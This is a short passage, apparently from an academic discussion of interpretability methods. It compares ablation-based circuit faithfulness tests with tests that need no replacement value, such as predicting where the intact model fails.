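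Evidence from a different kind of test adds more than another replacement value would. Zhang and colleagues checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes, but they still ablated everything outside the circuit. Their check therefore shares some of the errors of a faithfulness test, though it avoids the weakness of looking mainly at correct answers. Recording activations in the intact model, or using the circuit to predict where the intact model will fail, requires no replacement value. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that longer lists would confuse their model, and that result could not have been an artefact of mean ablation.
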